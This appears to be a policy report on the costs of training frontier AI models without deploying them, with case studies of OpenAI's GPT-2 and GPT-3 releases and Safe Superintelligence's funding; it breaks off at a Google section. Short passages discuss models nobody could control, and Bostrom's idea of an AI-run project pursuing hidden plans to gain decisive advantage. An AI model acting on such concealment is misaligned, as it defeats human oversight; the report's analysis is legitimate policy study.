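# Whether a leading AI project can afford to train frontier models without deploying them

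## What it means to train a model without deploying it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. The companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend billions of dollars a year on the work, and many of them count on customers to pay for it. But selling a model also shows rivals what it can do and lets them collect its outputs. A developer that keeps its best model to itself reveals far less to rivals, but it gives up the revenue from selling the model and must still pay for chips and staff. How hard that choice is depends on who else will fund the work and how much information about the model gets out anyway.

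*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported a debate at both companies over whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use. The employees worried mainly that nobody could control the models, rather than that rivals would copy them, but withholding a model costs the same for either reason.

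### Training, running and releasing

Training is the computation that produces a model, including the experiments that come before the final run. The model consists of weights, which are numbers learned during training, and whoever has the weights can run it. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or do work. Developers usually sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

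*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the final run as the last step of a long search. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute (computing capacity) in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final runs behind the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. This split is a large part of why secrecy is valuable, because a rival who learns which experiments worked can skip the ones that failed and reach the same result for a fraction of the money.

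People who call a model undeployed usually mean that it is in restricted release, where only customers or partners chosen by the developer can use it, or in internal use, where only the developer's own staff and systems run it. A developer has little reason to train a frontier model and not use it at all. In a public release, anyone who pays or signs up can use the model. In this report, withholding a model means training it without releasing it publicly, whether or not the developer uses it internally.

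*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a system still in development, an internally deployed system is already doing useful work. It may also differ from anything the company sells. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them write code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does sensitive work such as AI research inside the company, even if customers can use it too. That definition makes sense for regulating risk, but Kwon and Casper's is the useful one for asking whether a project can afford not to deploy, because a model that customers also use earns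 revenue.

Developers withhold nearly every model for some time before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between the first appearance of a frontier ability and its announcement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, there means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) So the practical question is how far a developer can extend this existing delay.

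### Why a developer might want a secret lead

A lead is the time by which one developer's best model is ahead of its nearest rival's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the early argument about leads and concealment in *Superintelligence* (2014). He was concerned about a project getting far enough ahead to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (quoted by a reader in the online discussion *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace, 2014).

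Bostrom thought human organisations were bad at pulling ahead without others catching up, because their staff have interests of their own and trade secrets get out. An AI system running its own project might do better, because its parts would share its aims and rivals would have no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe. It could expand while less of its knowledge spread, and it could pursue hidden plans for longer. The frontier companies of 2026 still employ people, so they are still prone to leaks, though AI is doing more and more of the work.

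Safety is a more sympathetic reason for a developer to want a lead. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide, summarises a passage in *Superintelligence* that describes a race in which every team sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) explains how a lead would help. If making an AI system controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, a team that does this work in a tight race may lose to a less careful one. Similarly, if the safe version runs a hundred times slower, only a developer with some slack can accept the disadvantage.

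A developer may also have commercial reasons to keep a model internal, since one that can do AI research may be worth more as labour than as a product. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which would make revenue from selling access look small. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds that selling such a model gives competitors the same tool. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026) argues that the choice depends on the size of the developer's lead. A developer far ahead should sell access at a high markup, while one with a narrow lead may do better to keep the model and sell products that rivals cannot build without it. This runs against the intuition that developers with the biggest leads have the most reason to withhold their models, but the argument considers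 only profit and leaves out what rivals learn from the sales. The article also concedes that withholding models would probably destroy API revenue just as the companies were preparing to go public.

Secrecy about the best systems might also slow a race, as Stix and colleagues suggest. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could speed up if they learn that a project has shifted a lot of compute towards internal use. Kokotajlo once thought openness was harmful for this sort of reason, but changed his mind. By 2025 he expected rivals to race about as hard as they could regardless, and foreign governments to find out anyway, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress. He seems right about how hard rivals would race, but even a rival working as hard as it can gains from learning which experiment to run next.

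*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) offers a toy model of how a secret lead grows. Each project produces innovations and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ones, and each project can also use its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard is therefore ahead, even if all the others together innovate faster. If it also adds to its hoard fastest, the gap widens. Kokotajlo pictured the leading companies going quiet for five years or so and living on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

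Two doubts about such arguments came up in the reading group. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, saw little reason to think a lead in AI would become decisive unless abilities jumped quickly. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, noted that a highly secretive project makes less sense if building AI is slow and incremental. Both points affect cost, because slower progress means paying for more years of secrecy.

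### Why others object

A product on sale generates user reports, outside research and press coverage. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use generates none of these, although it shapes later products. In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo objects that only a few dozen people would be checking whether the most advanced AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which warnings to take seriously. He warns that a mistake could be catastrophic, and that even if they got it right, they would hold unprecedented power. Bostrom conceded part of this in 2017, when he wrote that openness tightens the race but also makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI.

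Some of the companies' own statements suggest a similar view. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed hoarding in the week of the Big Technology article and called concentrated AI power "a terrifying thing". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The reasons for wanting a lead are also in tension. The safety argument works only if the developer uses the lead to improve safety, perhaps by slowing down, while the commercial argument is that the developer can use the withheld model to speed up research. Outsiders cannot easily tell which the developer is doing.

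### How a lead leaks

Catch-up time is how long rivals take to match a model, counted from some stated event such as its release. Leakage is anything that shortens it by passing rivals knowledge of the model or its methods. There are six main channels:

- Proof that something works, from a release or even a boast, tells rivals which line of research is worth paying for.
- Outputs can serve as training material for a rival's model, a practice called distillation.
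- Published methods, in papers or code, spare other developers the search.
- Staff who change employers take what they know with them.
- Theft can give a rival or a foreign state the weights themselves, or the notes on how to make them.
- Required disclosure puts facts about unreleased models into documents that people outside the company read.

Withholding a model keeps its outputs away from rivals and hides the proof for as long as nobody talks. It does much less to close the other channels, and it may even make theft more tempting. AI Frontiers notes that a state that wanted to reach the cutting edge would have to steal the internal models instead of waiting months for a release.

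Disclosure is the newest of these channels. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for reports on how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of compute or model family could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. They propose publishing only high-level summaries, or publishing after a short delay, and giving regulators and auditors the rest in confidence. That would probably keep the leak small if regulators can keep the information secret.

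### What withholding costs

The arithmetic here is this report's own illustration, with invented figures. Let R be a developer's cash, S its monthly spending on research, and G its monthly profit from deployment before research costs, which is what customers pay minus the cost of serving them. The developer's runway, or how long its cash lasts, is R/S months if it withholds all its models and R/(S − G) months if it sells access to them. If G is at least S, the seller's cash never runs out.

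Take a developer with $24 billion in cash that spends $2 billion a month on research:

| Monthly profit from deployment (G) | Runway when selling | Runway when withholding |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | 13 months | 12 months |
| $1 billion | 24 months | 12 months |
| $1.5 billion | 48 months | 12 months |
| $2 billion | no end | 12 months |

A developer with few customers loses about a month by not deploying its models, while one whose sales nearly cover its research loses three years. In practice the loss is smaller, because a company can withhold its newest model and keep selling older ones, at least until rivals offer something better. Investors can also add to R, though sales are part of what persuades them to.

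A developer that withholds its model has until its lead or its money runs out, whichever comes first, to finish its safety work. Suppose this developer is nine months ahead and a release would cut that to five. It could then finish Bostrom's six months of safety work while still ahead only if it withheld the model, and its twelve months of runway would cover the work. But a developer with the same runway, an eighteen-month lead and fifteen months of safety work to do would run out of money before it finished.

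Withholding also frees the chips that were serving customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists a frontier company's uses of compute, including training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) groups the competing uses into capability research, safety research and serving customers, which get 50, 5 and 45 percent of compute in the reference scenario. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving research's share would cut the pace to about 71 percent of its original level. Under the same assumption, giving capability research the customers' entire 45 percent would raise its pace by about 38 percent. The gain would be about 17 percent for a developer that already used 73 percent of its compute for research. Gan cites one company's 2026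 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

The freed chips still cost money. If they cost $1 billion a month, the developer in the example now spends $3 billion a month and its runway drops from twelve months to eight. Eight months at the faster pace yield about as much research as eleven at the old one, so the developer gets slightly less done before the cash runs out. This is worthwhile only if speed matters more than endurance. The chips also may not suit their new use. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", but Gan notes that in the same filing the company warns it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

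## OpenAI, 2019 to 2020: GPT-2 withheld, GPT-3 sold

OpenAI gave up almost no income when it withheld its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, because it was a research organisation with nothing on sale. Outsiders soon worked out that they could train a similar model for about $50,000. OpenAI later decided that it needed billions of dollars, and by June 2020 it was selling access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3.

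### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 can write whole passages of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced it on 14 February. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was trained on 8 million web pages. It was essentially an enlarged version of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI published a technical paper, a model less than a tenth of the full size, and code for generating text with that smaller model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

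OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2's weights because it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and that withholding the weights would only limit how many groups did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications.

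In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release and put out a version with 355 million parameters. It released one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing GPT-2. Selected partners could study the larger versions before the public got them, so GPT-2 was in restricted release for part of this time. Researchers at Cornell University, one of the partners, tested how believable people found GPT-2's writing.

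*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) defended the delay on OpenAI's behalf, arguing that it gave the company time to look for misuse of each size before releasing the next, and gave the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in Cornell's study had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

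### How two students rebuilt it

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated the cost of replicating the model. OpenAI had trained the original GPT in a month on 8 graphics processors, so a model ten times larger would need about 80 for a month. That would cost roughly $50,000 at Amazon's rates for spare capacity, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard thought replication would take another organisation at least a couple of months.

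Six months later, on 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, released a comparable model with 1.5 billion parameters for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains how they made it.

They knew from OpenAI's paper how the model was built and that its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They took the links from a public archive of Reddit posts and adapted existing software to collect the pages. OpenAI had released the encoder, which breaks text into the units GPT-2 processes, with its smaller models. For the training code, they modified Grover, a similar model that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study machine-written fake news and presented in May. Most of Grover's settings worked without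 much change.

The students had neither the original weights nor the original dataset, and OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned the text, so they had to guess which pages to filter out and how short a document could be. They wrote to GPT-2's creators several times but got no answers. Their guesses still did little harm. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On most datasets, their model's perplexity was only slightly worse than full GPT-2's and better than that of the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released two days earlier.

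Gokaslan and colleagues put the cost of training the model at about $50,000 of cloud computing, in line with Howard's estimate. Shevlane reports in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, that the students used about $500,000 worth of computing in total because they trained ten versions, the first of which turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought a patient imitator could train such a model for under $10,000.

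Google, one of OpenAI's main rivals, gave the students all the computing for their copy for free, apparently to help sell hardware. Gokaslan said Google wanted papers that showed off its own chips, which were for a while the easiest way to train such models. Google did ask the students to release the model quietly.

Still, copying GPT-2 from OpenAI's description took considerable work. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had announced a copy in June, also using free computing from Google. Leahy told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need", and spent around 200 hours on the rest. The result was much weaker than GPT-2, probably because Leahy had trained it on too little data. Leahy planned to publish it anyway, until a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that this would set a bad precedent for future cases where a developer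 had something dangerous and wanted time to think.

Companies were better placed than students to replicate GPT-2. By 20 August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model of the same type. Several companies held back their largest models, some out of respect for OpenAI's policy and some, like NVIDIA, to avoid bad press, but Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model in September.

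Shevlane estimated that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2, and called the staged release a partial success. That is a fair verdict on a policy meant to delay misuse. The policy would have been less effective at keeping a lead, because a rival with a private copy has caught up even if it never publishes it.

OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's weights, the part that was cheapest to replace. Others could repeat the training run for tens of thousands of dollars, and the paper showed that a bigger model of a familiar kind would write coherent prose. Howard argued that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" could not work once OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, because motivated people could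 reproduce the rest.

The withheld dataset was no harder to replace. The students published a substitute, OpenWebText, which people were downloading nearly 500,000 times a month by 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch also kept getting cheaper, and Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) put the cost at around $20.

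### Caution, publicity or a lead

Howard, who disagreed with much of the criticism, reported that many academics thought OpenAI had no reason to keep the model to itself except to generate hype. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) found opinion still divided six months later. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

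Shevlane's interviews support a more charitable reading. OpenAI's staff had been trying GPT-2 internally in 2018, and some colleagues urged them not to release it before the American elections that November. A senior employee recalled using it at an airport to generate fake news about Brexit and being alarmed at how good the results were. The employee also said the decision to withhold the model was partly "a symbolic thing". OpenAI expected much more capable models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding some back before it mattered.

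Competition also influenced OpenAI, but as a reason to announce GPT-2 rather than keep it secret. In January 2019 its staff read a Google post about a related system that mentioned generating long, realistic articles. They concluded that others were about to announce the same ability, and they wanted to be first so that they could frame the discussion. A developer trying to protect a lead would hardly have published the paper, and certainly would not have told rivals how much larger the new model was than the old one.

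The publicity theory is harder to rule out, since calling a model dangerously capable also advertises its capability. OpenAI publicly began seeking outside investors less than four weeks after the announcement, and the attention probably helped. But the same senior employee said that staff had expected a hostile reception, and OpenAI went on to spend months negotiating with partners and monitoring forums for misuse, which it probably wouldn't have done for publicity alone. Honest caution and a wish to set a precedent seem to explain most of what it did. GPT-2 is weak evidence about how well a determined developer could keep a secret, because OpenAI wasn't trying to keep most of its work on the model secret.

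### Investors who would wait for a product

OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donations, but by 2019 these were no longer enough. Fortune (2019) reported that Elon Musk, its biggest initial donor, had cut back his commitment early in 2018. OpenAI also had to rent computing at market rates, while many rival laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses.

On 11 March OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise the "billions of dollars" it expected to need for computing and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit, which kept control of the company. If a $10 million investment eventually earned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. The cap was so high that it would limit returns only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous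 scale, but it let the company offer investors a return while still claiming a charitable mission.

In the announcement, OpenAI also set out a plan to operate without customers. It said it could build the most value by working on new AI technologies, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". It was asking investors to fund its research until then, however long that took. If enough of them had agreed, OpenAI could have kept every model to itself without losing any expected revenue.

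Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July and became its exclusive cloud provider. By then OpenAI's plan had shifted slightly. "The most obvious way to cover costs is to build a product," OpenAI (2019) wrote on 22 July, "but that would mean changing our focus." It would instead license some of its pre-AGI technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing them to market. This compromise would let OpenAI earn money from its models while leaving much of the selling to another company.

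### GPT-3 behind an API

Eleven months later, OpenAI was selling a product. Its next language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. Both its parameter count and the computation needed to train it were over a hundred times those of GPT-2. GPT-3 could attempt a new task, such as translating a word into French, from a few examples in the user's request.

OpenAI was quieter about GPT-3 than it had been about GPT-2. The senior employee told Shevlane that GPT-3 had existed "for a long time" before the paper came out in May 2020, and that OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months out of concern about how AGI would be developed. OpenAI then tried to make the paper dull by filling it with graphs and giving little prominence to examples of the model's writing. But the employee didn't think a delay of a few months mattered much, and described the wait as nerve-racking because another developer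 might publish first. A developer that keeps its lead secret can end up with no benefit from it, including credit, if a rival announces the same result first.

The API began in early January 2020 as an internal tool. Some researchers had noticed that the more colleagues could try a model, the more they learned about it, so they built a simple way to send it requests. Others soon saw that it might work as a product. The employee said the Microsoft agreement gave them "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and that showing they could do so helped the relationship with Microsoft.

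On 11 June OpenAI (2020) opened the API to selected customers. It described selling products as one way to "make sure we have enough funding to succeed", and gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights:

- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights anyway.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, whereas it could not recall a model that people had downloaded.

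OpenAI's need for money was a reason to let people use the model, but its worry about misuse in 2019 had been a reason to withhold the weights. The API let it sell access without releasing them. OpenAI could also read the text going in and out, and it reviewed each application before it went live. With GPT-2, it had attached a licence asking people to use the model responsibly, but it had no practical way of enforcing the licence around the world.

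Selling also distracted OpenAI less than it had feared the year before. The company now said the API had sharpened its focus on general-purpose AI. That claim was partly salesmanship, but it had some truth, since customers were paying for the same general model that the researchers wanted to improve.

OpenAI opened the API as a restricted release, which it called a private beta. By 22 September 2020, it had received tens of thousands of applications for access, and it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft's investment presumably still covered most of OpenAI's costs that year. Early on, the API was probably as valuable for showing investors that people wanted the models as for the fees it collected.

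GPT-3 proved much harder to copy than GPT-2. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI had trained it, Shevlane could find no equivalent that anyone was free to download. The API was only part of the reason. OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-3's method too, and Shevlane attributes the difference to scale. If a hundred times the computation had cost a hundred times the students' $50,000, a single training run would have cost about $5 million, and a team would also have needed the engineering skill to keep that much hardware working together. This was beyond most students and university laboratories, even with a friendly sponsor, but within reach of large companies. The two years are therefore better evidence of how long OpenAI kept GPT-3 from the public than of its lead over Google.

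GPT-3's size helped OpenAI's business because people who could not afford to train or run the model themselves had to rent it from OpenAI.

But having customers brought GPT-3 the attention OpenAI had tried to avoid. Interest jumped in mid-July 2020, nearly two months after the paper, when early users began posting what they had made with the model. Shevlane found in tweets from the period that mentions rose within days from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular examples showed GPT-3 writing working software, which was far more persuasive than anything in the paper.

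The API also left GPT-3 open to distillation, but in 2020 OpenAI probably helped rivals more by showing that scaling worked. Leahy, who by then studied such models professionally, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most researchers had thought it silly to just make models bigger, and that this belief had usefully slowed the field. He said OpenAI had "just torched all of that". Keeping the weights behind an API did nothing to prevent this, because rivals learned from GPT-3 that it was worth paying to train a similar model themselves.

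## Safe Superintelligence and Google's early chatbots: projects that did not need sales

In 2019 OpenAI asked investors to wait for their returns until it had built safe AGI, but fifteen months later it was selling a product. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, has since found investors willing to wait. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*).

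A few years earlier, Google could do without AI sales more easily than Safe Superintelligence, because its advertising business could pay for any chatbot it wanted to build. Neither company needed customers to keep its research going, so their cases show what a developer gives up besides revenue by not deploying.

### Three rounds of funding and no product

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
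|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks ($500 million), Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $5 billion | not disclosed | Nvidia |

SSI had ten employees at its first funding round, according to a Reuters report in Business Day (2024), so investors put in $100 million per employee. Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) noted that the investors paid in cash rather than cloud credits, which left SSI free to choose whose chips to use.

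The second round valued the company more than six times as highly as the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* noted that it still had no product or stated business model. If both valuations included the new money, investors got a fifth of SSI for the first billion dollars and a sixteenth for the next two billion. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* cited a source who said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the chip maker Nvidia had also invested. Reuters could not determine the terms.

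Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) again in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the amount, but a person briefed on the deal told Seetharaman of Reuters that Nvidia was buying $5 billion of equity. SSI announced that the money "will let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

The total is less certain than the table suggests. The three rounds add up to $8 billion, the same figure given in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. But SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites the data firm PitchBook for a total of more than $7 billion, and the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026) reports that SSI had raised that much before Nvidia's deal. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*,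 that SSI had raised $3 billion. If PitchBook's figure excludes Nvidia's money, SSI therefore raised about $4 billion in the following eight months without anyone announcing it. A company this secretive could have done that, but the $8 billion total has better support.

Both sums, $3 billion and $7 billion, are small beside what the leading sellers spend. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, or about $1.4 billion a quarter. At that rate, $3 billion would last about two quarters and $7 billion would last five, before any spending on inference. The sums have since grown. In the week of the SSI deal, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for a single OpenAI data centre project in Ohio, fifty times what it was putting into SSI.

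SSI has lasted this long because it has spent so little. Twenty-two months passed between its first round and Nvidia's investment. Unless it borrowed, it cannot have spent more than about $140 million a month on average out of $3 billion, or $320 million out of $7 billion. Multiplying its compute by ten will shorten its runway considerably, even if newer chips do more work for each dollar. If, hypothetically, SSI's compute used to cost $50 million a month and the bill rises fivefold to $250 million, Nvidia's $5 billion would last twenty months.

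### Whether a small budget is enough

Sutskever argued to Patel that the gap in research spending was smaller than it looked. Much of the money that rivals raise goes to inference. They also need engineers and salespeople for their products, and some of their researchers work on product features. The remaining money is split among many projects. Testing new ideas has also taken little compute in the past. By Sutskever's account, no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64 graphics processors, equivalent to about two of today's.

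Patel replied that the estimate for OpenAI already left out inference, which is true and seriously weakens the first part of the argument. The part about splitting money between projects is stronger. SSI could have spent at most about $1.6 billion a year out of its $3 billion, while a rival that divided $5.5 billion equally among four lines of research would give each about $1.4 billion, less than SSI could give to one. Patel also asked how SSI would know which of fifty ideas was the next transformer, since other researchers had come to trust the transformer only after testing it at increasing scale. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else. Eight months later, in the post that Dina quoted, the company announced that "our research is worth scaling".

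If Sutskever is right that good ideas take little compute to test, secrecy matters more. A rival who learned SSI's idea could test it just as easily, then train a model with it on far more hardware than SSI owns. SSI's lead, if it has one, depends almost entirely on nobody else having the idea. The company has published no paper and shown no model, so outsiders can't tell whether it is ahead of anyone.

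Israel Hayom (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that SSI discouraged its staff, then about 20 people, from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering the office. When Patel asked how models might learn from as few examples as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions on the subject but declined to give them.

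A small staff also helps, because it gives rivals fewer people to hire away. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, Gross, then its chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever told Patel that Gross was the only person to leave for Meta, and noted that the move brought "a lot of near-term liquidity", meaning money Gross could spend soon. Employees of a company with no revenue hold shares that may be worth a lot on paper, but they may have to wait years to sell them.

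### What investors bought, and what they saw first

The early investors relied mostly on Sutskever's reputation. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* attributed their interest to his reputation and to the novelty of SSI's approach, about which the company had explained almost nothing. Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current boom in 2012, and had worked on the GPT models. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that even investors had received only limited insight into SSI's research. This arrangement is ideal for a developer that wants to keep its methods secret, but very few people have a record that investors would accept in place of evidence.

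Nvidia saw more of SSI's work, investing "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to NVIDIA (2026). This makes sense from Nvidia's side, because the amount was larger than both earlier rounds together and the reputation of SSI's founder had not grown. But showing research to an investor is a form of leakage, and Nvidia sells chips to SSI's rivals and has invested in some of them, including OpenAI. The two companies also agreed to use SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI" in developing Nvidia's computing platforms. If Nvidia changes a chip to suit SSI's method, other developers will be able to buy that chip and try to infer the purpose of the change.

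Even if nobody at Nvidia ever reveals anything about Safe Superintelligence's research, rivals learned from the investment that a well-informed company had looked at the research and then put money into it. That is some evidence that there's an idea worth looking for, though it would be stronger if Nvidia had no other reason to invest.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to invest in SSI. Semafor described the deal as Nvidia paying for a customer, since much of the $5 billion will come back as purchases of its chips, and somebody else will want the computer if SSI fails. Nvidia also took business from Google, whose chips SSI had mainly relied on until then, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. So Nvidia could benefit even if it had little confidence in SSI's research.

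This kind of funding is vulnerable because Nvidia earns its cash by selling chips, largely to companies that are losing money while they sell access to models. Axios reported renewed worries that such "circular" deals could put the wider financial system at risk. Although SSI doesn't need its own customers, it depends on AI companies that have customers to keep buying chips, or at least to keep finding investors who will pay for them.

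Alphabet competes with SSI through its own AI division, has supplied it with chips through its cloud division, and owns part of the company. A cloud supplier can tell when a customer suddenly orders far more capacity, even without reading the customer's code.

Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides holds a stake in SSI, said publicly that the company would launch its first model around the end of August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Globes also estimated, without citing a source, that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Some of them may feel they have waited as long as they agreed to. In 2024 Gross told Reuters that SSI wanted backers who would support "a couple of years" of research before it brought anything to market, and that period ended in September 2026.

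Globes also reported speculation that SSI had built a model whose weights change as it reads, whereas other models' weights stay fixed after training. No model had appeared by 25 November, when FutureSearch estimated a 3 percent chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 and a 40 percent chance that it would show the public nothing through 2028. These are one forecaster's estimates, based on very little public information. So far, though, nobody seems to have forced SSI to release anything.

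### Why SSI might release something early

Sutskever has become less sure about waiting. He told Patel that waiting lets SSI avoid the "rat race" and difficult trade-offs that companies in the market face, and come out only when it is ready. But he answered "Maybe" when Patel asked whether the plan was still to go straight to superintelligence.

One doubt Ilya Sutskever had about SSI's plan was that it might take too long. He guessed that an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. SSI's money is unlikely to last even five years at the company's new size, and no investor is known to have promised to fund it for twenty. Asked how SSI would make money, he said the answer would "reveal itself".

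His other doubt was about the public. Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance, because people find powerful AI hard to imagine and reading about it is no substitute for seeing what it does. He expected that once AI started to feel powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety and governments would want to act. A company that keeps its best model private does nothing to bring about that change.

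Patel also argued that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and that it isn't obvious why AI would be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot to superintelligence would end in a gradual release, so the only question was what to release first.

The kind of system Sutskever hopes to build may matter more for secrecy than any of his stated doubts. He described it as starting out like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to learn, then picking up each profession by working in it. A developer of ordinary language models can finish training and then decide whether to release them. If Sutskever's system learns most of what it knows on the job, SSI can't keep it out of workplaces without also withholding much of its training, because internal use might teach it to do AI research but would not teach it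 medicine.

Sutskever seems to accept that SSI would lose some of its lead by releasing a product. Patel suggested that the first product built on a new approach would show everyone else how to do it. Sutskever thought it would only be clear "that something different is possible, and that is information", and that others would then try to work out the method. He expected that, as usual, rivals would scramble, produce something similar after a while and push prices down.

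### Google's chatbots

Google had no such worries about money. Alphabet made a profit of $76 billion in 2021, mostly from advertising. That was more than nine times the $8 billion SSI raised in its three rounds.

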